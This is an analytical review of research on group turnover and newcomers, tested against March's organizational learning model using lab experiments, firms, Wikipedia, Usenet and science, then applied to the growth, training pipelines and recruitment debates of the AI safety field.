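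A group's recent record also affects how much influence a newcomer has. In one experiment, teams of a commander and two subordinates monitored planes in a simulated airspace. The experimenters let some teams choose their own strategy and assigned one to the others. After a shift, they told each team that it had succeeded or failed, then replaced one subordinate with a collaborator of theirs, who suggested a different strategy. The newcomer had more influence over teams that had been told they failed, and over teams that had not chosen their own strategy.

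Newcomers in March's model also have more influence when the code is poor, but these teams were reacting to what someone had told them, not to the actual quality of their strategy. A group that wrongly thinks it is doing well would presumably see little reason to listen to newcomers. Researchers who reviewed fifty years of work on the subject found that groups use newcomers' knowledge relatively rarely, although they are more open to it when its merits are obvious.

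### Newcomers who change how the others think

Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale (2009) recruited members of fraternities and sororities, the social clubs at American universities. Three people from the same house discussed a murder case and tried to identify the culprit. After about five minutes, a fourth person joined them from either their own house or a rival one. Harvard Business Review's *Why Diverse Teams Are Smarter* reports that the groups joined by an outsider were more likely to name the right suspect but less confident in their answer. They also thought they had worked together less effectively.

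In Kellogg School of Management's *Embracing the ‘socially distinct’ outsider* (2009), Phillips attributed the outsiders' effect to how existing members reacted to them. A member who agreed with an outsider risked looking disloyal to his friends, she argued, so he took more care to justify his opinion on its merits. The rest of the group then worked harder to settle the disagreement. She said the outsiders did not contribute better ideas, and did not necessarily know anything new, ask harder questions or hold out for a different view. An earlier version of the paper, *The Pain is Worth the Gain*, adds that when the newcomer came from the same house, members who sided with the newcomer felt supported but performed worse than members who did not.

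Newcomers in March's model can improve the code only by holding a better belief, but those in the 2009 experiment improved the group's decision by making the old-timers examine the beliefs they already had. A newcomer's presence may make a group think harder even if the group fails to use what she knows, so the 2009 and 2026 results are compatible. Phillips and her colleagues gave every group a newcomer, so they showed that outsiders were more useful than insiders, but not that either was better than adding no one.

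Anyone who judged the effect of the newcomers by asking members how well their group worked together would have picked the wrong groups.

### What leaves with an experienced member

A working group depends on its members knowing who is good at what, so that each can specialize and ask the others about everything else. Psychologists call this a transactive memory system. Lewis and Herndon (2011) describe the experiment by Liang and colleagues that prompted much of the research on it. Groups had to assemble an electronic device, and those whose members had trained together remembered more of the procedure and performed better than those whose members had trained separately.

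A group whose members trained separately is a little like one that has just replaced everybody with equally skilled strangers. Each member knows how to do their part of the task, but they don't know one another. March's model leaves out knowledge of one's colleagues, so it probably understates how much departures harm work that people divide among themselves.

When a group replaces only one member, it may overlook what the newcomer knows. Lewis and colleagues (2007), in *Group cognition, membership change, and performance*, examined how a group can use both the old-timers' collective knowledge and a newcomer's expertise. They distinguished the structure of a transactive memory system from the processes by which members use it. The distinction suggests one way the newcomer's expertise could go unused. The old-timers' picture of who knows what is still mostly accurate, so they have little reason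 to revise it. They may bring the newcomer the questions her predecessor used to answer and never discover what she is good at.

How much a departure disrupts a group may depend on who talks to whom. Argote, Aven and Kush, in *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*, proposed that it matters how many direct channels a group has and how clear it is who coordinates the work. This might help explain why high turnover did less harm to hierarchies than to teams in Carley's simulations. A newcomer who reports to one coordinator has to establish one working relationship, while a newcomer to a team where everybody talks to everybody has to establish several. The advantage would disappear if the coordinator left.

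Groups can also improve while losing their experienced people. Baum and colleagues describe an experiment by Insko and others (1983) in which three groups of four made and traded origami. About every 20 minutes, one member of each group left and someone with no experience took over. Production still rose from generation to generation, so what members passed on must have outweighed the practice lost with each departure. However, folding paper is quick to teach, and the result may not hold for work that takes years to learn.

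### Comparisons with groups that stayed together

Choi and Thompson (2005) tested whether turnover helps groups generate ideas. In two experiments, groups whose membership changed between tasks produced more ideas, and more kinds of ideas, than groups that kept the same members. In the second experiment, the benefit depended on how productive the newcomers had been in an earlier task, and productive newcomers also made the old-timers more creative.

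This supports the first step in March's argument, that new members increase the variety of ideas in a group. It provides little evidence about the later steps, because a long and varied list of ideas may contain few good ones, and the group may not pick them out. The benefit also depended on how capable the newcomers were, not just on their unfamiliarity, whereas March's newcomers can be useful even though their beliefs are random.

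Arrow and McGrath (1993), in *Membership Matters*, followed 22 groups of three to five people over a longer period. The researchers sent some groups a temporary guest, and others changed because members were absent. Both kinds of group did better than stable ones on a task that required them to reflect on how they worked together, but not on other kinds of task. Perhaps a guest or an absence makes people notice habits they otherwise take for granted. These changes were milder than turnover, because a guest leaves and an absent member usually comes back.

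None of these experiments varied both the rate of replacement and the speed of teaching, so none tests March's claim about how the two interact. The anagram task could be adapted to do this. Some groups would keep the same four members, while others would replace one member every 12 minutes or every hour. Half of the groups could explain everything to a newcomer at once, and the other half could say very little. The experimenters could also change the length of the pause halfway through without announcing it, as Baum and colleagues suggested, and see which groups noticed first.

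Such an experiment would still last an afternoon. The experimenters would know the answer, and the participants could discover it by counting their coins. A newcomer who is right about the anagrams can prove it in a few minutes. It is much harder to reproduce work in which nobody can check an answer for years and a group has to decide whether to believe a newcomer before it can find out whether she is right.

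## Field studies of firms, online communities and sciences

Field studies can cover work whose value takes years to appear, because firms, websites and sciences leave long records of who took part and what they produced. But researchers usually can't decide who leaves or when. People often quit a firm because it is failing, and a failing firm may dismiss staff, so poor performance can cause turnover. Firms with higher turnover would then show worse results even if the departures had done no harm.

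Researchers also have no list of true answers like the one in March's program, so they have to measure knowledge indirectly, using things such as profits, patents, quality ratings or citations. Each of these can change for reasons unrelated to what a group knows.

### Turnover inside one company

*Corporate Hierarchy and Organizational Learning*, an article in *Organization Science*, applies March's model to Motorola, the American electronics manufacturer. The researchers used 24 years of company directories to measure how many people joined and left Motorola's corporate staff and its subunits. They used patents to measure how often the subunits produced inventions that combined existing ideas in new ways.

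Their results suggest that new ideas from arrivals may be critical, but that departures mattered more for this kind of innovation because they broke up established habits. Departures from the corporate staff mattered most. The researchers' explanation is that corporate staff learned from the code more slowly than subunit members did but could update it more quickly.

In March's model, a newcomer replaces each member who leaves, so the model cannot separate the effects of departures and arrivals. But his rules imply that a departure alone would rarely help, because a long-serving member who agrees with the code has no influence on it. If departures helped at Motorola, its long-serving staff were probably doing something that members in March's model cannot do, such as defending established practice against colleagues who wanted to change it. The closest equivalent in the simulations is Rodan's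 lax threshold for joining the superior group, which may have let the converged majority outvote newcomers.

The result for corporate staff makes some sense in March's terms. If people at headquarters learn the code slowly, a newcomer there keeps her different beliefs longer, and she is also better placed to get them into the code. March never simulated this combination. Turnover harmed the code in his slow-learning organization, but everyone there learned slowly, and no group had special power over the code.

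The main confounder is strategy. A company that decides to change direction may replace its headquarters staff and redirect its research at about the same time, and that decision would then have caused both the departures and the unusual patents. The researchers partly addressed this by using internal corporate documents to trace changes in the code, which should link turnover to innovation. They also found that technical and nontechnical staff had different effects, as did arrivals from inside and outside the company. A single turnover rate for the whole firm would have hidden these differences.

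Even so, these patents come from one company, and a new combination of ideas is not necessarily a good one. They are better evidence that turnover increased exploration than that it made Motorola's shared beliefs more accurate.

### Turnover and performance across firms

Studies that compare many firms usually measure current performance rather than novelty, and on average they find that firms with higher turnover perform somewhat worse. Executives are worth testing as a possible exception, because they have the most influence over a company's decisions and many people believe that top management teams become complacent if nobody leaves.

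The University of Kansas' *Research shows too much executive turnover hurts companies* describes a study of how companies performed after top executives left. Guthrie, one of the researchers, thought that companies were sometimes too quick to remove top managers and expected too much benefit from it.

Performance also affects turnover here, which could bias the result in either direction. Boards often replace executives after a bad year. If the company's problems continue, the departures look harmful even though the problems came first. But an exceptionally bad year is often partly bad luck, and the next year tends to be better whoever is in charge, which would make the departures look helpful. A fair comparison needs companies that had equally bad years but kept their executives.

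An average relationship can also hide a benefit from moderate turnover. Suppose three otherwise identical firms have turnover of 0, 10 and 40 percent, and score 70, 80 and 50 for performance. A straight line through these points slopes downward, although the firm with no turnover would gain by moving to 10 percent. To find the best level of turnover, researchers have to fit a curve and include enough firms above and below that level. If nearly all the firms in a sample are above it, researchers will see only that less turnover would be better.

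Research on networks of collaborating firms has found this kind of peak. Firms produced the most inventions when the membership of their part of the network changed at a moderate rate, and when they moved between parts at a moderate rate. The newcomers in these networks are whole firms, each with its own staff and procedures, so the finding supports March's general idea but doesn't show how many employees a firm should replace. Inventive firms may also attract new partners, which would produce part of the pattern even if turnover had no effect.

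### Why performance can fall while shared knowledge improves

March's result concerns the organizational code, but a firm's sales or output in a given year depend heavily on what its employees know and can do. Even in his model, the code can improve while employees' average knowledge falls, because newcomers who improve the code also lower that average until they have learned it. Such a firm would have better designs and procedures but a workforce that was worse at using them.

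Real firms also pay for recruitment and training, which March left out. They bear most of these costs within months, but a better code may take years to affect results. A study that compares turnover and profit in the same year will include nearly all of the cost but little of the benefit.

March also expected turnover to help only under certain conditions, and an average combines firms that meet them with firms that don't. For example, if a third of firms taught recruits quickly and gained 3 percent from moderate turnover, while the rest taught slowly and lost 4 percent, the average effect would be a loss of about 1.7 percent, even though no firm in the sample had that result.

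These explanations reconcile March's claim with negative averages, but they also make it hard to refute. A defender of the claim can always say that the firms in a disappointing study taught too slowly, or that the gains had not arrived yet. A proper test would measure the speed of socialization and the quality of the shared code separately from current output, and check whether turnover improves the code mainly where socialization is fast. The Motorola study comes closest because it looked for changes in the code, but it covers only one firm.

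### New and experienced editors on Wikipedia

Wikipedia, which volunteers write, has far more turnover than most firms. On the English edition, about 60 percent of registered users stay for only a day. Wikipedia stores every version of every article, so researchers can see who contributed and when.

Ransbotham and Kane (2011), in *Membership Turnover and Collaboration Success in Online Communities*, studied the histories of 2,065 Wikipedia featured articles, which the site's editors consider among its best. They found that keeping the same contributors helped up to a threshold and hurt beyond it. Articles with a mix of new and experienced contributors were more likely to win featured status and less likely to lose it later.

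Since higher retention means lower turnover, this is the same general shape as March's curve for fast socialization. Like his organizational code, an article also keeps people's contributions after they leave. An experienced editor who leaves takes her knowledge of the subject with her, but her paragraphs stay until somebody changes them.

Someone who is new to a Wikipedia article may have edited hundreds of others and know the site's rules well, so she may need less teaching than a recruit in March's model. The main confounder is attention. An article that is already improving, or whose subject is in the news, may attract new contributors and win featured status without the newcomers having caused its success. Featured articles are also a selected group, so the best mixture for them may not be the best for a neglected article.

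Kane and Ransbotham (2012), in *Collaborative Development in Wikipedia*, examined 16,068 articles in Wikipedia's medicine project, using the community's own quality ratings and the number of views. Articles with more contributors tended to be of higher quality, but only up to a point. This result is closer to one about growth than turnover, since an article can gain contributors without losing any. Disputed subjects probably attract many editors and are also hard to write about well, so the number of contributors may not be what limited the quality of the busiest articles.

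### Usenet's Eternal September

The best-known story about an online community with too many newcomers comes from Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups that began around 1980. Many of its users were at universities, and every September a new class of students got access. They posted in the wrong groups, repeated questions others had already answered, and broke rules they didn't know. Regular users corrected them, and within weeks most of the students had learned the customs or lost interest.

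In 1993 and 1994, commercial internet services, most notoriously America Online, began to connect their customers to Usenet. These customers arrived throughout the year and in much larger numbers than the students had, so the regulars no longer had quiet months in which to catch up. Early in 1994, one regular remarked that September 1993 was the September that never ended, and the period became known as Eternal September.

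This was growth rather than turnover, at least at the start, and the newcomers seem to have overwhelmed the people who had to teach them. When teaching slows, the share of members who haven't learned the customs rises even if the group is growing no faster than before. Those members can't teach the next arrivals either, which may slow teaching further.

Eternal September is weak evidence, though people in AI safety cite it as a warning. The story comes mainly from regulars, who had reason to resent the change, and it has no comparison group. Newcomers may have seen a closed club opening up where regulars saw standards declining. Usenet also faced spam and, later, competition from websites, so its eventual decline had several possible causes. The story shows that informal teaching can fail when newcomers no longer arrive in manageable batches, but not at what rate of growth this happens.

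### How Wikipedia's defenses drove away good newcomers

Wikipedia faced a similar influx of newcomers and kept its standards, but doing so had drawbacks. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) report in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* that the number of active editors on the English edition grew from hundreds in 2001 to a peak of 56,400 in March 2007, then began to fall. As the site grew, editors tightened their rules and built software to deal with vandalism. Some programs removed damaging edits automatically, while others let a person reject a suspicious edit with one click.

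The researchers wanted to know whether the community was rejecting more newcomers because the newcomers had got worse. They randomly sampled 100 new editors from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Two researchers and three experienced Wikipedia editors judged from each person's first edits, without seeing their dates, whether the person was sincerely trying to contribute. Sincere newcomers counted as desirable even if their edits were not yet much good.

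The share of desirable newcomers fell from 92.2 percent in early 2005 to 79.8 percent in early 2006, and then stayed fairly steady. What happened to them changed much more:

| Desirable newcomers | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Another editor undid at least one of their first edits | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

Desirable newcomers had about 40 percent lower odds of staying if others had undone their first edits, even after the researchers took account of the year and how much each person had edited. The drop was larger if somebody had used one of the software tools, though the estimate of this additional effect is very imprecise.

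The rise in early rejections can't by itself explain most of the fall in survival. It affected about 12 more newcomers in every hundred, of whom about three would have stayed at the earlier survival rate. Even if all 12 left, that accounts for only about three of the 14 or so per hundred by which survival fell. The rest of the decline must have had other causes, possibly including later rejections, the deletion of new articles (which the researchers counted separately), or the growing complexity of the rules. Halfaker and colleagues claim only that the community's reaction caused the decline at least in part, and they also found that survival fell over time for reasons they did not identify.

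Rejection also became less personal. By custom, a person whose Wikipedia edit was undone could discuss it with whoever undid it. In 2010, editors who undid newcomers' work by hand replied to 56 percent of the newcomers' attempts to do so, while users of Huggle, a program for judging edits quickly, replied on average to only 7 percent. A newcomer could therefore learn that her edit was unacceptable without learning why, which is a poor way to teach the code and gives the community no opportunity to learn from her.

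The written rules also became harder to change. Editors accepted 27 of 217 proposals for new policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006, and by 2011 there were only 16 proposals. Editors rejected changes to existing rules more often as the years passed, particularly changes by newer editors. Newer editors had more success with essays, which anyone may write and which are not binding. In March's terms, the code was learning less from recent arrivals. The editors who stayed were probably those who accepted the rules most readily, which would have reduced the variety among long-serving editors. March warned about a similar effect when an organization recruits people who already agree with it.

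The strongest rival explanation is that the encyclopedia was filling up. By 2009, the articles newcomers edited were four times as long as in 2004, and edits to longer articles were more likely to be rejected. Halfaker and colleagues reply that only 0.362 percent of articles had a "good" rating, so plenty of work remained. This is only a partial answer, because the remaining work may have been harder. For example, reorganizing a long article about a famous city takes more skill than adding a missing fact to it.

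Wikipedia is also a single case, so TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018), in *Revisiting “The Rise and Decline” in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, repeated the tests on hundreds of wikis hosted by the company Wikia. They reproduced the findings their data let them check. These wikis covered many subjects and grew at different times, so the pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to Wikipedia in 2007.

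Wikipedia's tools removed vandalism quickly and saved volunteers a great deal of work, and Halfaker and colleagues think quality would probably have suffered without them, so these findings don't show that Wikipedia should have left edits unscreened. The avoidable mistake was treating clumsy but sincere edits much like malicious ones. Rewriting a clumsy edit takes longer than deleting it, but it keeps whatever was useful and shows the newcomer what the community wants.

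### Who enters a field after a star dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

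They used the content of papers to define the small subfields in which each star had worked, 3,076 in all. They matched these with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive, using features such as the star's age and the number of citations to the star's paper. The estimated effect is the change in a subfield's output after its star's death, compared with the change in the matched subfields over the same period.

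After a star's death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Collaborators had accounted for only about 11 percent of the subfield's activity, so total output rose by about 5 percent, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The additional papers came mostly from people who had previously done little or no work in the subfield, though most of them were not new to science.

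The increase was largest among papers that later became highly cited:

| Long-run citations of the paper, compared with others from the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | -3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

The changes in the bottom three rows are statistically clear, while those in the top three are too small to distinguish from zero. The entrants worked on questions already central to the subfield but drew on more recent research and on sources from outside it. Their papers did not generally overturn what the subfield believed.

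This design deals with reverse causation better than the studies of firms do. Scientists may leave a subfield because it is declining, but the decline is unlikely to cause their deaths. The two sets of subfields were also developing in similar ways before the deaths. The main results also held for the scientists who died suddenly, about 41 percent of the total, which matters because a star who knew she was dying might have arranged for a successor.

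Why outsiders had stayed away is less clear. Only three of the 452 stars had recently served on panels that award grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and only three had edited journals, so few of them could have blocked anyone directly. The researchers think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Consistent with this, entry rose by about 13 percent after the deaths of the more highly cited stars and by only about 4 percent after those of the others. Entry was also weaker where the star's collaborators held influential positions. These comparisons are less secure than the main result, because subfields with very eminent stars or powerful collaborators probably differ in other ways too.

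March's model has no equivalent of a member whose reputation discourages others from contributing. In these subfields, as at Motorola, a departure seems to have mattered because it made room for other people's ideas. The entrants do partly resemble March's half-taught newcomers, since they already shared most of the general knowledge of their science but had not absorbed the subfield's outlook.

The benefit to science as a whole is uncertain. The entrants did not publish more in total, so their new papers at least partly replaced work they would have done elsewhere. High citation counts show that other scientists used the new papers, but not that the papers were right. Azoulay and colleagues also say that a dominant figure may be useful when a field is young, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on one another's work. They draw no policy conclusions and warn that fields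 with a different structure may respond differently.

### Large fields and their canons

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, found that prevailing ideas change less often in fields with many newcomers, though one might expect the reverse if newcomers bring new ideas. They examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects, with 1.8 billion citations among them, and compared years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many.

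One of their measures was the correlation between the rankings of a subject's 50 most-cited papers in consecutive years, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a subject publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one publishing 100,000. In the largest subjects, annual citations to the most-cited papers did not fall on average, while citations to papers just outside the top 1 percent fell by about 17 percent a year.

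Citations also became more concentrated. When electrical and electronic engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent received 16.7 percent, and the share of the least-cited half fell from 43.7 percent to just over 20 percent.

New papers in large fields were also less likely to displace older ones. The researchers counted a paper as disruptive if later authors tended to cite it without citing the work it built on. About 49 percent of papers were disruptive when a field published 1,000 a year, but only 13 percent were when it published 100,000.

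Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers with too many papers to read may judge each new one by its relation to work they already know, so authors learn to present their ideas as extensions of famous papers. And when many new ideas appear at once, they compete for attention, so perhaps none spreads far enough to change the field. In small fields, papers that reached the top 0.1 percent typically took about nine years to do so. In the largest fields, the few that got there usually took less than a year, which suggests that a good idea without immediate fame had little chance of gaining acceptance gradually.

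The main confounder is age, because fields usually grow as they get older, and an old field may have a stable canon simply because it has settled its basic questions. *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* compares each subject with itself over time and controls for the calendar year. In that analysis, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of aging. On this estimate, growth from 1,000 to 100,000 papers would raise the correlation by 0.18, much less than the 0.49 difference in the simpler comparison. Size still seems to matter, but the headline figures probably exaggerate its effect.

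Some of what remains may be statistical. If the leading papers in a small field receive only a few dozen citations each, chance can easily reorder them from year to year. In a large field they may receive thousands, so the same amount of real change would reorder them less. Citation counts also cannot show whether a stable canon is mistaken.

The study counts papers rather than people, so it doesn't measure recruitment directly. A field can also publish more because each scientist writes more, or because existing scientists move into it. The study does provide some evidence about who relies on the canon. In electrical engineering, the same authors became more likely to cite the most famous papers as the field grew. The size of the field when an author published mattered at least 16 times as much as its size when the author entered.

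Experienced researchers also came to concentrate on famous papers, even though they had trained when the field was smaller and they presumably had more time to read unfamiliar work. So the concentration was not mainly a habit that people picked up as newcomers and kept. Teaching recruits more slowly would not solve this problem, because their colleagues would still lack the time to consider their better ideas.

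## How fast AI safety is growing and what its members report

The largest subjects that Chu and Evans studied publish 100,000 papers a year. AI safety is much smaller, with perhaps one or two thousand full-time workers. It has grown quickly, and its members disagree about whether that growth has helped.

### Counting the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and about 500 did non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy.

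For *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese listed all the organizations he could find, including 67 active technical ones and 49 non-technical ones. He estimated the staff of each from its website, LinkedIn and its published work, and called the final figures intuitive guesses. At AI companies he counted only teams that worked full time on safety, and he acknowledged that he might have underestimated the numbers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. His spreadsheet mistakenly listed one organization twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. A reader thought dozens of organizations were missing, and McAleese agreed to add the ones the reader named. The duplicate makes his total too high, but the omissions probably have a larger effect, so the true number is likely to be above 1,100.

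McAleese's growth rates are less reliable than his total. He reports that between 2010 and 2025 the technical workforce grew by 21 percent a year and the non-technical workforce by about 30 percent. But he assumes that every organization has had its current number of staff since the year it was founded. He therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year since 2010. This leaves out growth within existing organizations, so it makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow. One reader recalled at most 30 people doing this kind of research in 2015, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high.

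The 30 percent figure also can't be a constant rate, because it comes from a straight line. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth falls as the field gets bigger.

*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives a much steeper rise, from "a few dozen" full-time workers in the field in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. It calls this growth of 3,000 percent.

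| Figures compared | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| McAleese's fitted curve for technical workers, 2010 to 2025 | 21% |
| McAleese's totals for 2022 and 2025 | 40% |
| 80,000 Hours' figures for 2017 and 2025 | about 54% |

The second figure partly reflects better counting, since McAleese's 2025 list includes organizations he missed in 2022. The third depends on what "a few dozen" means. Growth to 1,100 people averaged 44 percent a year if it means 60 and 61 percent if it means 24. In recent years the field has probably grown by 25 to 50 percent a year, but these data don't support a more precise estimate.

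The usual total of 1,100 AI safety workers may be too low. The 80,000 Hours guide also reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and that nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. They would make up almost all of a field of 1,100, so either the field is much larger or BlueDot counts many jobs that McAleese would not.

### Training places and the people who teach

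These counts stop at 2025. For 2026, Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that run training programs, expect the field's programs to train around 2,000 research fellows and around 300 fellows in other kinds of work, according to 80,000 Hours. A fellowship is typically a few months of supervised work, often part-time. Some people do more than one, so there will be fewer than 2,300 new people, and many of them will not get a job in the field. Even so, the programs will offer about twice as many places in a year as the number of full-time workers McAleese counted.

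MATS, one of the best-known programs, pairs early-career researchers with mentors. It places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to *Where do MATS alumni go*, an analysis of the program's data. It therefore appears to have enough mentors, though these figures don't include how many hours each mentor gives. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and the acceptance rate fell from about 15 percent in 2024 to between 4 and 7 percent more recently.

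Other programs aim to reach more people at less expense. Kairos, which had three employees in January 2026, has since announced that it raised $50 million to bring more people into the field. It runs SPAR, which it describes as the field's largest research training program. According to the same announcement, its strategy until this year was to build programs with a low marginal cost per participant. That works for reading lists and recorded lectures, but less well for anything that needs an experienced researcher's attention, because an hour spent on one newcomer can't be spent on another.

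People with that experience seem to be scarce. 80,000 Hours describes a field with many early-career people and few seasoned managers, where experienced staff sometimes have to manage others even though they would be more useful doing something else. One policy institute received thousands of applications for a three-month fellowship, while only a few qualified people responded to its search for someone to help run it. Another program trains students to run university groups, but most of its participants so far have gone into research instead.

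### Who stays and who leaves

In *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Christopher Clay reviewed the profiles of more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job. Over 10 percent did another fellowship afterwards, which he thought was not very efficient. At two of the nine, almost a third had done another fellowship before or after.

MATS says that about 80 percent of its alumni remain in AI safety. But its 2025 alumni survey had only 123 respondents, and *Where do MATS alumni go* warns that they were mostly the engaged and successful ones. Alumni who left the field have little reason to respond.

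People can also remain in the field without having a steady job in it. MATS followed one group of 18 fellows for five months after they had finished an extension of the program. Six were doing independent research, four were in doctoral programs, three were at established organizations and three were unemployed. The group is too small to support any percentage, but it shows that "still in AI safety" can cover very different situations.

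Some critics worry that safety programs mainly train people who then help make AI more powerful. *MATS alumni impact analysis*, published in 2024, identified only three alumni doing such work, including one on the Anthropic team that does the initial training of its models. The analysis first listed five, but two had not finished the program in the period it covered. People who had left safety work were probably less likely to respond, so three is best treated as a minimum.

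This evidence all concerns recent trainees, so it doesn't show how many experienced researchers leave each year, which we would need to know to estimate the field's turnover rate. The nearest evidence is a mental health survey in which 45 percent of respondents had considered cutting back or leaving and 59 percent reported burnout. It had only about 80 respondents, who were self-selected, and some of them worked on animal welfare or other causes.

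Zsolt Kelly Bene compared these results with surveys of early-career academics that he had found with the help of a chatbot. He argued that the strain might be typical of competitive intellectual work rather than specific to AI safety. In one of those surveys, 51 percent of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of their mental health. But many people who consider leaving a job stay in it for years, so none of these percentages measures the rate of departure.

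### What brought people in

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, surveyed several hundred people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, asking what had influenced their careers. In 2023, 60 percent of the 329 respondents named, without prompting, a program or organization that the funder was supporting as one of their four most important influences. The most common answers were university groups (25 percent), 80,000 Hours (20 percent) and conferences run by the effective altruism movement (12 percent), which tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. The writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first AI safety institutes, came next with 11 percent. Only 2 percent named MATS, which was still new.

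80,000 Hours cites the survey as evidence that recruitment efforts work. The survey shows that many people now in the field passed through a few such programs and remember them as important, but not how many would have entered the field anyway. The funder chose whom to ask, had paid for many of the programs, and did not survey people who attended the same groups and conferences but then did something else. A student who already cared about AI risk would also be more likely to join a university group about it.

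If a quarter of the survey's respondents came through university groups and a fifth through one career organization, many of them probably read the same things before they met an established researcher. Unlike March's newcomers, they may have learned much of the field's code before joining it.

### The complaint that newcomers crowd out research

Members of the field have argued about growth for years. In one online debate, a participant estimated that the field then had about 150 researchers, and another asked whether it should aim for 10,000. A critic replied that many of the people most likely to make progress on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) were "busy dealing with all the newcomers to the field". The critic had interviewed leading researchers and said that many, though not all, complained that their surroundings had become worse for intellectual work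 as "more and more people with less context" joined their social circles.

We know these complaints only secondhand, from an opponent of fast growth. Established members of any group may also remember its early days fondly, as Usenet's regulars did. But the complaints describe a plausible problem that March's model leaves out, which is that newcomers take up experienced members' time and attention.

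The critic also expected growth to reduce the variety of research. The critic argued that large groups reward conformity, partly because a member can do more harm to a group than good, which makes the others cautious. Ten thousand people who did not understand the problem would optimize something easier to measure, as the critic thought cognitive psychologists had done with statistical significance.

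The advocate of growth replied that more people try more things, and that 10,000 researchers would not all need to work together because they could be spread over hundreds of organizations, each no more crowded than before. When another participant pointed to the many recently founded research groups, the critic answered that there were still almost no new agendas, since nearly every approach was at least five years old.

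If newcomers mostly join existing lines of work, the number of groups rises while the range of ideas stays the same, so counting groups and counting agendas can give opposite impressions of a field. The advocate offered explanations for this that were unrelated to the field's size. Founders may be unusually talented, and they have no existing agendas to join. Newcomers may also defer to earlier members because they have taken to heart the advice to be modest and find a mentor. If this socialization is the cause, slower recruitment would not fix the problem.

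### How MATS answered the charge

In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023), Ryan Kidd replied to critics who said that programs like his produced more researchers than there were jobs, pushed talented people towards making AI more powerful, and filled the field with naive or deferential views. He called these concerns "real and important".

Kidd responded to the concern about jobs by pointing out that three alumni had started teams or organizations that hired others. He responded to the second charge by arguing that most of the program's scholars were graduate students who would have worked in AI anyway. MATS also offered much less money than an industry internship and required applicants to know the material of an introductory AI safety course. Kidd estimated, with reasons but no data, that one additional safety researcher was worth five to ten researchers working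 to make AI more capable, so the benefit would outweigh the harm if a few scholars per cohort left for capabilities work.

His answer to the third charge bears most directly on March's concern. Scholars were to own their projects, and after a month they had to write a plan explaining what danger they were addressing and how their work would reduce it. They were advised to "download but don't defer" when learning their mentors' views. They spent more time with one another than with their mentors, and the program housed people from different research groups together so that they would argue. Seminars included speakers who disagreed.

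These precautions are sensible, and several scholars did change mentors when their interests diverged, but none of this shows what happened to the scholars' opinions. Two of Kidd's answers also conflict a little. Recruiting through AI safety and effective altruism networks and requiring an introductory course help exclude people who only want a job in AI, but they also favor applicants who already think as the field does. March expected such recruits to be a poorer source of new ideas.

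Kidd wrote that if advanced AI was a long way off, slower and more careful research would be prudent, because rapid growth carried the risks his critics described. But he thought it was probably close, and that the field should therefore do as much work in parallel as the supply of mentors and good applicants allowed. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how soon advanced AI will arrive. Someone who expects it in five years has less time to wait for a small group to find better ideas than someone who expects it in thirty, and so may accept a good deal of confusion in return for more researchers.

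### The case for faster growth in 2026

Many funders and organizers now want the field to put more effort into recruiting and training, which they call fieldbuilding or capacity-building. 80,000 Hours writes that an hour of good fieldbuilding "can enable many hours of direct work". Someone who helps ten people into useful jobs may achieve more than they could have alone, even if they get only a fraction of the credit for those people's work. Leaders across the field told 80,000 Hours that many people in research and policy jobs should be doing fieldbuilding instead. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025.

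Advocates also point out that AI companies are hiring faster. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, so a safety field that grew by 21 percent a year would have shrunk relative to OpenAI.

The multiplier argument includes the work that recruits go on to do, but not the time of the people who supervise them or any effect on everyone else's work. 80,000 Hours discusses several ways fieldbuilding can backfire, but does not mention crowding. It says people may leave more useful work to join the field, do a bad job, or alienate possible allies, and a poor introduction may put off the most capable people. The organization thinks these outcomes are much rarer than good ones, but admits that it is hard to survey people who never got involved.

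80,000 Hours and the critic in the earlier debate agree that a few people do much of the most valuable work. 80,000 Hours concludes that the field should search widely for more of them, because finding even one is worth a great deal. The critic concluded that the field should protect the time of those it already has. Which matters more depends on how often a larger intake includes someone exceptional, and on how much of the existing researchers' time the other newcomers take up.

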